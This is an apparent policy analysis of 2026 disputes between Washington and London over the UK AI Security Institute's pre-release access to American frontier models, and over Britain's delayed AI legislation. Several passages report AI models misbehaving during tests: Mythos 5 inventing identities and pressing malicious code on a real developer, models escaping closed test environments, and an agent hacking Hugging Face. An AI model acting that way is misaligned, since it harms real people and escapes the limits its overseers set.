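David Sacks, a member of the president's circle, objected. On 13 June he had accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Two weeks later, after the GPT-5.6 request, he wrote that the United States had chosen to win the AI race by favouring innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". The two positions are compatible if he accepted action against one model he thought unsafe but feared that such action was becoming routine.

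On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks took this as evidence for his argument. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, adding that the rest of the world would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

AISI estimated that Chinese models lagged by four to seven months in hacking skills in mid-2026. A month's wait before each launch would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The loss would not grow with each model as long as the company's staff could use the model under review, because they could keep developing the next one while officials examined it. But AI now does much of the coding and research at these companies, so locking employees out of their best system would slow development. The reported limits on staff access could therefore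 do more harm than the delay to customers.

Kimi K3 also weakens the security case in a way Sacks did not dwell on. If a Chinese model that anyone can download is nearly as good at hacking, holding back an American one protects defenders for only a few months, and allies waiting for it may start using the Chinese one.

### Shared standards as a defence

RUSI accepts that some models deserve scrutiny on security grounds, but objects that each company now settles the terms alone with Washington, so pressure falls on one firm at a time. A company that has just received the supply chain label can hardly refuse "voluntary" access. RUSI wants companies, governments and independent testers to agree on published criteria for what triggers a review, who counts as trusted and how long access lasts. It argues that such a standard would not remove the pressure, but would let a company point to a rule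 that its competitors also follow.

RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum that a cyber review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable". The order's history suggests that the period was a compromise, since it falls between the 90 days in the draft and the 14 that some in the industry wanted, and AISI's fullest tests take several weeks.

One objection is that a standard has no force against a government willing to use export law. Commerce did not need Anthropic's agreement in June, and a published rule would have given the company a better argument but would not have kept Fable online any longer. Standards bodies also tend to move more slowly than governments tightening security, as RUSI admits, so it proposes starting with basic disclosure and a common vocabulary. Its idea works better when a government is making requests than when it is issuing orders. The joint comments from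 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the summer are a small example, because the White House gave way on the one point that became public. But the companies were bargaining for their own freedom to develop models, and there is no sign that they asked for anything on behalf of foreign testers.

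## The September 2026 block on British testing and its reversal

In September 2026 AISI began to lose access to new models because Washington wanted to see them first. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind, and the next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models.

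AISI's director acknowledged to Parliament that the institute lacked Mythos 5.1. But the first accounts of the White House request came from anonymous sources, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything else.

### Mythos 5.1 goes to Americans only

As in June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says Mythos 5.1 had different safeguards, designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes two schemes for admitting partners, one for people who defend computer systems and another, which Anthropic said it had developed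 with the US government, for life scientists.

Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to admit more partners, in the US and abroad, "as quickly as possible". It had used very similar wording about Mythos 5 on 30 June, the day Commerce lifted the export ban. The Americans-only list in June had a legal basis, because Commerce had approved it while a licence requirement was in force, but no public order required a licence in September.

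AISI could presumably still have used Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but that is a poor substitute for a pre-release test. The public had the model by then, so attackers could already look for flaws in its safeguards. Fable's filters would also have hidden much of what the testers wanted to see.

Until then AISI had early access to new models. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late July it was testing Mythos 5 with the filters switched off.

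The Financial Times reported the change about a week after the launch. It said that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations, and that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before release. The Next Web reported that the officials who described a "wider protectionist shift" to the Financial Times also thought Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

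The Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied the report. It told ITPro that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before.

### What AISI's director told Parliament

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, was already in some difficulty with MPs over a separate matter. The Commons Business and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, had asked in July to meet the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained on 7 September that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away. He wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce and asked for a reply by 15 September, but did not mention Mythos 5.1.

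De Zoete did mention it when he wrote to Byrne that month, presumably in reply. ITPro quotes him as saying that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI still saw some of the world's most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that its relationships with developers let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", Mint reported.

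This is the firmest evidence in the affair because a named official, de Zoete, gave it in writing to a parliamentary committee. It establishes that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 at launch. It is weaker evidence that nobody else abroad had the model, since de Zoete was repeating Anthropic's announcement and AISI could hardly check the company's list of partners, though nothing has emerged to contradict him.

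His reassurance about "capability jumps" is less convincing, because Anthropic was advertising the 5.1 pair as the most advanced models in the world for coding and knowledge work. AISI never claimed to test every model, and a minor update might not be worth testing, but if Anthropic's claim was even roughly true, Mythos 5.1 was the kind of model the institute exists to examine.

In the passages that ITPro and Mint quote, de Zoete gives no reason for Anthropic's decision and does not mention Washington. The White House may not have made a request at that point, or he may not have known about one, or he may have preferred to deal with it in private.

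### The request to hold models back

Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers, Politico reports*. They said the request came from ONCD, the White House cyber office that had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in June. The official said Washington wanted to review new models and secure American systems before its partners got the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

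A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), so the request was very likely real. One American official might exaggerate a policy to help their side of an internal argument, but a British official had little reason to confirm a false and embarrassing story. Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and the White House answered neither outlet.

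enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story, describes the choice that the companies faced. They could shut AISI out, or they could risk annoying Trump's White House. Later headlines, such as the one LBC ran in October, spoke of the White House reinstating Britain's access, and LBC called the measure a ban. Nobody has produced an order, though, and a company that ignored the request would have broken no published rule.

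No one has yet said on the record when ONCD made the request, whether it was in writing, which models it covered, or whether OpenAI complied.

The scope matters because the companies had just released more models. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro understood the request to cover these models and wrote that AISI would not get to test them. But they were already on sale when Politico published, and anyone in Britain could use them, so the aim cannot have been to keep foreigners away from the models themselves. For these models, AISI would have lost its chance to find problems before launch and its access to any special versions with weaker safeguards.

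Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's report, called the request a change of policy, while the American official presented it as standing practice. Both could be right. In June AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, while the US government was also testing them. If the practice was only that Washington should finish first, AISI might not have noticed it until the American review ran late and left too little time before launch.

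The American review had good reason to run late. CAISI had no permanent director and only a few dozen technical staff, enikos.gr reports, while the number of models it had to evaluate kept growing. AISI has more than 100. The National Security Agency also takes part in the American reviews, so CAISI's staffing may not be the only thing that determines their pace. But a rule that Britain cannot begin testing until Washington has finished could leave the larger team waiting for the smaller one. Two teams working at the same time would find more faults before a launch than either would alone.

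### What ministers would not confirm

The story broke two days after Andy Burnham, the prime minister, met Trump in New York, where Burnham was promoting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI at the United Nations. British officials played the story down. The government said in a statement that Britain was a world leader in AI security and that AISI worked closely with the US government and both companies. It did not say whether anyone had asked the companies to stop.

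Ministers kept to that line. The Indian Express noted in October that they had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The only publicly confirmed loss is Mythos 5.1, and the report of a general request rests on unnamed sources. It is not certain that AISI lost access to all new American models in September, and there is no confirmed list of the models it missed.

The government had some obvious reasons to stay silent. Burnham was in New York offering the institute as a centrepiece of international AI safety, and admitting that two American companies could stop sending it models would have undercut him. A public complaint might also have made it harder for the White House to back down. But the silence meant that MPs learned about a national security matter from newspapers, and it let the government claim a success in October for ending a problem it had never acknowledged.

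### When did the request begin?

Much of the argument about motives depends on when ONCD made its request, and nobody has published that date. If the request came before 1 September, Anthropic may simply have been complying when it left AISI out. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the American move did lead Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. Politico had been more cautious in September, reporting that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far.

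The release of GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with LBC's version. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1, and both de Zoete and the Cabinet Office say that AISI tested it before release. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "critical". If a general request was already in force, either OpenAI disregarded it, American officials finished with Astra in time for AISI to test it, or AISI received the model before the request arrived.

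The second possibility seems the most natural. OpenAI had shown GPT-5.6 to officials before its launch in the summer, so it probably did the same with Astra. But ONCD may have made its request later in September, perhaps with the 22 September launches in mind. Anthropic would then have held back Mythos 5.1 without being asked, or after talking with officials about that model alone.

### Three explanations and three awkward facts

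An American company might withhold a model because of domestic preference, security screening or its own caution. None of these reasons explains every part of the September case.

The official's own words support **domestic preference**. "Because they're American companies" refers to ownership, and the same reason would apply to a harmless model. American organisations, including private ones, also had Mythos 5.1 while the testing body of a close ally did not. If security were the only criterion, one would expect AISI to get access before most commercial partners.

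Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, expected more such blocks. He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so may see a network of safety institutes led from London and dependent on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years, he wrote, "is unserious". The reversal a month later is some evidence against his view, because an administration that saw the institute as a foreign regulator would have had little reason to give way so soon.

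Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, suggesting that the country might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". This doesn't explain why Britain lacked Mythos 5.1, because no organisation outside the United States had the model, including those in countries with no Online Safety Act. At most, a grievance against Britain could explain why Washington was slow to make an exception for it.

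Anthropic's worldwide sale of Fable 5.1 is also hard to reconcile with a preference for American customers, since a British business could buy the same underlying model as its American competitor on the first day. If Washington was involved, it allowed the ordinary commercial product to be sold abroad but withheld a specialist version and early testing. That restriction is much narrower than the June export ban, and the phrase "protectionist shift" overstates it.

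**Security screening** is a good explanation for the block's narrow scope. Mythos 5.1 had fewer barriers to hacking and biological work than Fable, so a cautious official would worry about it more. Screening also fits the stated purpose of securing American systems first, and the fact that the restriction ended.

Astra also complicates this explanation, because a screen that let a "critical" model through to AISI but stopped Mythos 5.1 would need some further reason for the difference. The most likely reason is again that American officials had finished with Astra but not with Mythos 5.1. However, American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Trump's June order puts the government's review before outside partners' access, so the review should have been over. The Americans might still have needed time to repair the flaws the model had found. But repairs can take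 months, as they did for the open-source flaws Anthropic reported in the spring, so the block should have lasted longer if the White House had been waiting for them.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, The Next Web reports. Bloomberg reported that it did not have Mythos 5.1. So the Americans were willing to let at least one foreign public body use a powerful hacking model. But ENISA got Mythos 5 nine days after Anthropic had launched its replacement, and 72 days after Commerce lifted the export ban. The delay is consistent with a security motive, because a model is less sensitive once defenders have had it for some months. It would also suit anyone who wanted to keep Americans ahead.

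Anthropic's own caution best explains why it and OpenAI behaved differently in the same week. Anthropic had lost two products to the June export order, while OpenAI had only delayed GPT-5.6. Anthropic might therefore have restricted a new Mythos to Americans after only a hint from officials, or without one. Its announcement mentioned coordinating wider access with the government, which suggests that it did not want to send the model abroad until officials were comfortable.

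Anthropic may also have been reluctant to give AISI a stronger model with its filters off because, five weeks earlier, in late July, models that AISI was testing had acted against real people. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the worst case, it invented identities, sent malicious code to a real software developer and pressed the developer to accept it. The developer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of a security alert and found no resulting harm.

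No report names this as the cause, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The other two unsanctioned actions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI still let AISI test Astra. Anthropic had similar trouble itself. On 9 September it published a review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were meant to be closed. Concern about AISI's security would also not explain why no other foreign organisation had access to Mythos 5.1.

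The most likely explanation is that Washington wanted its own officials and organisations to have new models before foreign ones, and that Anthropic was unusually careful. Washington's reasons were partly about security and partly that the companies were American. Anthropic applied Washington's preference more strictly than OpenAI did, at least at the start of the month. If a dated copy of ONCD's request showed that the request came before 1 September and named Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's caution would matter much less and the British officials' word "protectionist" would be easier to defend.

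### Whether a law would have helped

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. He worried that if the better-equipped tester does not see a model, nobody may examine it as thoroughly, which would be a loss for Americans too. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

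Compulsory testing would have been awkward to apply in this case. A British law would most naturally require a company to let AISI test a model before selling it in Britain, and Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. But Fable 5.1, which is the same model underneath, was on sale in Britain, so Parliament could have required Anthropic to give AISI a version with its filters off as a condition of selling Fable there.

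That would have left Anthropic with a British legal duty that conflicted with an American request, and possibly with a later American order. The company could have resolved the conflict by delaying Fable's British launch. The voluntary system leaves AISI without access to some models, and under a compulsory one British customers might lose access to them too. A compulsory system might still be worth having, because companies are reluctant to give up a market as large as Britain's, and a legal duty would have given Anthropic a reason to refuse the White House. But the law's effect would have depended on how much the US government cared about the issue.

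### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models for UK testing*. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

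Narayan gave the British account in a speech in London the next day, saying that the government had worked closely with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, NDTV Profit reported. The word "retain" implies that Britain had never lost access. That matched the official position that nothing much had happened, even though the government was accepting credit for fixing the problem.

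He also said that AISI was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". That Google model was the only one he named. Politico had reported a request to OpenAI and Anthropic, so AISI's work on a Google model does not show that either company had resumed sending its models. Narayan may have had a harmless reason for choosing it, such as Google having agreed to the publicity, but naming an OpenAI or Anthropic model would have been stronger public evidence that the block was over.

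The end of the block is better documented than its beginning, but only on the British side. A British minister said publicly that AISI would be able to test the latest models. No American official seems to have publicly confirmed a request or its withdrawal.

### What ended it

Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together and made the breakthrough possible. The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying. The two accounts are compatible, and both give the credit to people in London. Executives may have played a larger part than either suggests, because their companies had reasons to want AISI back. The institute finds faults in their safeguards free of charge, and OpenAI had publicly complained in June about restrictions that kept new tools from partners abroad.

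The American administration was also changing its approach. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters took the reversal as another sign of a softer stance on international safety work. The administration had started to worry more about models misbehaving after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, and it might have decided that an experienced foreign tester was useful.

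The block may have ended simply because American officials had finished reviewing the models, which was all the companies had been asked to wait for. The June order contemplates up to 30 days for a review, and 19 days passed between the launches of 22 September and the Telegraph's report. If so, the British lobbying would deserve less credit, and the same wait could return with the next model. The Telegraph, however, reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Without a statement from Washington, it is hard to know whether officials abandoned the rule or had finished applying it to one batch of models.

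No report suggests that Britain made any concession in return for the reversal. The digital services tax, for example, appears to have survived the October Budget. If the Americans were using AISI's access as a bargaining chip, as they had used the technology memorandum, they gave it up for no publicly known gain.

### How long the gap lasted

The Telegraph's report came 17 days after Politico's and 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. The public had known about the request for 17 days, but ONCD may have made it weeks earlier. The 40-day figure is a better guide to what AISI missed, though it could be off by a few days in either direction because nobody has said when the institute's access to any particular model resumed.

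Anthropic released the successor, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, 69 days after Mythos 5.1. AISI therefore lacked access to Mythos 5.1 for at least about 58% of the time that it was Anthropic's newest model, assuming the reversal took effect when the Telegraph reported it. The 40-day delay, though short for a trade dispute, was long for a testing body that often has only days to examine a model.

A delay after launch also does more harm than the same delay before it. If AISI had received Mythos 5.1 on 12 October, it would have had four weeks before the model was replaced, enough time for most of its tests. Any findings could have helped Anthropic with the next version, but they would have come too late for the launch of Fable 5.1, which the public had been using for six weeks by 12 October.

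### Whether AISI ever tested Mythos 5.1

De Zoete's letter and the September reports show that AISI did not have the model at launch, and there is no public evidence that it has received it since. In October, Narayan promised that the institute would be able to test "the latest generation of models", which could include this one, but Reuters noted that he did not specify all the models under evaluation.

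The institute's later publications don't settle the question. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published on 23 October, examined why Mythos 5, a Claude model the institute already had, attacked a real software project in July. Studying Mythos 5 could not have shown the institute how Mythos 5.1 would behave, although it could have revealed something about the family of models.

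AISI publishes only some of its findings, so it may have tested Mythos 5.1 after 12 October without publishing the results. It may equally have decided to concentrate on newer models, or never have received Mythos 5.1. The reversal allowed companies to share models with AISI but did not require them to, and neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have said that Anthropic shared this one.

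The reversal, as Narayan described it, also did not give British organisations the right to use such models for their own defence. He said two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, and he announced a task force to protect government systems. A bank or hospital that wanted Mythos 5.1 for similar work still needed Anthropic to admit it as a partner.

### Why Narayan would not call it permanent

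When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models.

His caution was justified. The White House had made an informal request and then, according to the Telegraph, withdrawn it. It could quickly make the same request again. Neither government published an agreement specifying which models AISI should get, how long an American review may delay them, or what Britain could do if the access stopped. AISI's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, so they would not oblige either company to refuse such a request.

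A written agreement between the governments would have helped, but perhaps only a little, since Washington had suspended the signed technology memorandum within three months. A published limit on the length of American reviews might do more, because companies could send AISI a model when the time ran out without guessing whether officials would object.

Narayan used the same speech to argue that Britain should build more technology of its own, LBC reported. That would give the country more influence in the long run. AISI's access to the next American model still depends on whether the company will share it and whether the White House will allow that.

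## British rules for AI companies and American objections

Britain has no law specifically for companies that build frontier models. Existing regulators oversee the use of AI in their own sectors, so Ofcom covers social media and the medicines regulator covers medical devices. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had not produced them, and some critics blame the US government.

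### Paris and the new name

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, but Britain and the United States refused. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons in nearly the same words when writing to a member of the House of Lords.

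Downing Street insisted that "this isn't about the US". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to identify anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with. The official reasons seem weak, since a vague declaration is easy to sign. But nobody has produced evidence that the US asked Britain not to sign, and Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

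Two days later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better described what its staff had always done, and that their work did not focus on "freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias". JD Vance had told the Paris summit that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship", so Kyle was probably writing partly for an American audience.

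Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the change as Britain aligning itself with Trump. He pointed out that the institute had studied social harms and invited grant applications on them, so Kyle's claim of continuity was not quite right. Birtwistle worried that nobody would take up the work on bias. Meyer was wrong to think the institute had also stopped studying the danger of humans losing control of AI. Kyle's statement mentioned risks from the models themselves, and AISI has since tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research. The institute dropped the part of its work that Trump's supporters disliked most and kept its tests for dangerous capabilities. It also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office.

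The government announced the new name on the same day as an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. It disclosed no financial terms. The agreement was not exclusive, but it made the government a prospective customer of a company whose models its own institute was testing.

### The AI bill that did not arrive

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (both quoted in Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In November 2024 Kyle said he would bring in the law within the next year, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

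On the day Britain declined to sign in Paris, MPs asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, about the bill. He said "there is no Bill at the moment", a UK Parliament transcript shows. But he promised a consultation, a law limited to frontier models and a statutory footing for AISI.

In June 2025 Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported that the bill would be delayed by at least a year while ministers prepared a broader law that would also cover copyright. In July a minister told the Lords that the government was preparing the consultation and that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", according to Westminster Brief. No consultation seems to have followed. By December Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, no longer expected a general AI bill in the next session of Parliament. *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (Hersey, 2025) reports that she preferred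 laws on particular problems, such as protecting children online.

The King's Speech of May 2026 left the bill out. It included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which RPC's *UK AI regulation* says would create "sandbox" powers. A sandbox lets a firm try out a product under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed, so this bill would loosen rules. RPC also records a private member's bill in the Lords that would have created an AI Authority. That bill never got past its first reading.

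Pressure to legislate rose in the autumn, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction and AI agents attacked government systems abroad. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans, because it lacked the data centres and energy to build one and its copyright law stood in the way. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites a lawyer who thought he had overstated the law. Even if he were right, his argument would apply only to models built in Britain, and the models that worry people are built in America and China.

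Days later he sounded more willing. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the speech that also announced AISI's renewed access to American models. He said the government would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the Lords, to find out about serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as hospitals and power companies, and not to the AI company whose model caused it.

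On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, warned MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement, and said he would chair a new cabinet committee on the subject. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help evaluating their models. The announcement relies on the companies' cooperation, as the Bletchley agreement did in 2023. Two and a half years after the manifesto, the government has not published a draft bill or a date for one, and AISI still has no statutory footing.

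### Was it Washington?

The bill began to fall behind schedule just as Trump returned to office. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, told a newspaper that the committee had asked Vallance whether the bill's absence was a response to Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation. An MP also asked him whether Trump's repeal of President Biden's AI order had affected the drafting. Vallance did not answer directly, saying there was no bill for it to affect.

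He was more revealing when he said it was "pretty pointless" for one country to end up with completely bespoke rules. Ministers wanted British law to fit with American and European law, and the United States had just scrapped much of its own. A government with that aim might delay its bill even if nobody in Washington asked it to.

In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, Critch and Luke doubt that Trump was the main cause. They argue that Labour wanted light rules from the start, because it had promised economic growth above all and hoped AI would supply it. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, called light regulation a source of strength for Britain. The wording of the two 2024 promises also supports their view, since the commitment softened between the manifesto and the King's Speech, about four months before Trump won the election.

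Their argument still leaves room for American influence on the decision. They also say ministers knew that AI company heads would be less likely to invest in Britain if it regulated models more strictly. Most of those companies are American, so fear of losing their investment could have had the same effect as a threat from the White House.

Ministers' links with the industry are close enough to make such influence easy. By September 2026, Matt Clifford, who drew up the Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic, one of the companies that the promised bill would cover. He intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it involving AI. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), a letter to Narayan, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked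 what would stop Clifford passing on commercially valuable information. There is no sign that Clifford had the job in mind when he wrote the plan, or that Anthropic opposed a British bill.

Ministers may have held the bill back to please Washington, but the United States still suspended the technology memorandum about a week after Kendall ruled out a bill for the next session. This explanation for the delay had weakened by the summer of 2026, because Trump had by then signed his own order on reviewing models and his Commerce Department had forced one off the market. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons that even Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wanted compulsory vetting before release, according to Westminster Brief. British ministers still had no bill. However, American officials may resent British controls on American companies that they would accept from their own government.

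American pressure probably made an already reluctant government more cautious in early 2025. It seems to explain little of the delay since then, which has more to do with the government's hopes for growth, its preference for narrower laws and its decision to combine frontier safety with copyright.

### A power to stop a release

On 16 June 2026, four days after the American export ban, a member of the Lords said AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, "yet the model was released by Anthropic regardless", and wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent launches in Britain.

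According to Westminster Brief's record of the debate, the minister did not dispute the finding. Anthropic had said that no tester found a universal jailbreak before the launch. Both accounts can be true, because a tester may find a jailbreak that works for one kind of request without finding a universal one. The debate left unclear how serious AISI thought the flaws were and whether Anthropic fixed them before the launch.

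The case for a power to block doesn't depend on Fable, though. A company that has spent a fortune on a model, with rivals close behind, is badly placed to judge whether a remaining fault justifies a delay. AISI can now tell the company about the fault but can't make it delay the release. Companies have also fallen short of voluntary promises before. In July 2025 a peer complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 without the safety document that companies had promised at Bletchley. A year later OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In a letter to Narayan, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the hack.

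The minister answered in June that regulators for each sector were "best placed" to know the risks and how to reduce them. She added that the government had already advised companies on basic precautions, which would blunt many of the new models' abilities. This is sensible for most uses of AI. The Bank of England knows more than AISI about what would happen if a trading system failed, and a bank has to protect itself from hackers whatever software they use.

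Regulating AI at the point of use works less well for a model that can help anyone attack targets in any sector, because a criminal who uses Fable to break into a hospital's systems is not in a regulated sector. The Financial Conduct Authority can tell a bank to repair its systems faster, but it has no say over what Anthropic releases. Vallance accepted this distinction in 2025, when he said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use but that the most advanced models needed separate treatment. Ministers have since repeated only the first point. Narayan gave that answer in April 2026 to an MP who had asked about independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, according to Parallel Parliament.

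A power to block models would have its own limits. AISI could keep a model from British customers but could not stop a hacker abroad from using it to attack Britain. The power would therefore be useful mainly as a threat, since a company might fix a fault everywhere rather than lose the British market. AISI would also need more time for testing. It had three working days for some of its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and tests that short would provide little evidence for a ban, which a company would probably challenge in court. Parliament would have to decide what level of danger justifies a ban, since every set of safeguards has some weakness.

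The other worry is that compelling companies to cooperate would end the voluntary access AISI has now. Companies show it weakened models and unreleased safeguards, perhaps partly because it can't use what it learns against them. If the institute could stop a launch, company lawyers would have good reason to hand over only what the law demanded. Vallance stressed in 2025 that the big companies want to work with AISI, and the minister said in June 2026 that it had early access because developers respected it.

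This is a real drawback, but it looks smaller after September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI even though the institute had no power over the company. A law could also have AISI test models and another body decide what to do about the results, though companies would still know that their disclosures might reach that body.

Some companies may object less than ministers expect. On the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and independent testing and let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. But he seems to have meant an American law. The US government can already stop Anthropic's sales by letter, so accepting its veto is a much smaller concession than accepting a second one from the British government.

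### The Online Safety Act and chatbots

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to remove illegal content and protect children. Ofcom enforces it and can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Parliament designed the Act for services where users see what other users post, so it fits chatbots badly. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) records a letter to MPs in which Kendall said that generative AI came within Ofcom's new rules for crises only if it met the Act's "user-to-user" definition. On this reading, the Act covers a chatbot that posts pictures on a social network but may not cover a private conversation with the same chatbot.

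The gap became a political problem when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, produced sexualised images, more than three million of them according to Dodds in the Commons. She complained that AISI's testing had not prevented this. Narayan replied that some of the images were already illegal. The government then took powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to apply rules on illegal content to chatbots they had not covered. It also banned apps that digitally undress people and required platforms to take down intimate deepfakes within 48 hours.

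The American objection is about free speech. Britain applies its rules to American companies because they have British users, and a firm that applies one set of rules worldwide for convenience may remove posts that Americans have a right to read. The risk of a fine based on worldwide revenue makes it safer to delete a doubtful post than to defend it. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP who wants tougher rules, conceded to Kendall that it can be hard to tell when a post has become illegal.

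The American objection is weakest for the Grok images, because Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, which gives American platforms the same 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. It is much stronger for false claims about politics or public disorder, which are often lawful. After unrest in Belfast, Kendall told MPs that she would now focus on misinformation. In the same hearing, MPs complained that Ofcom was too lenient, and one said people felt it existed to protect large technology companies.

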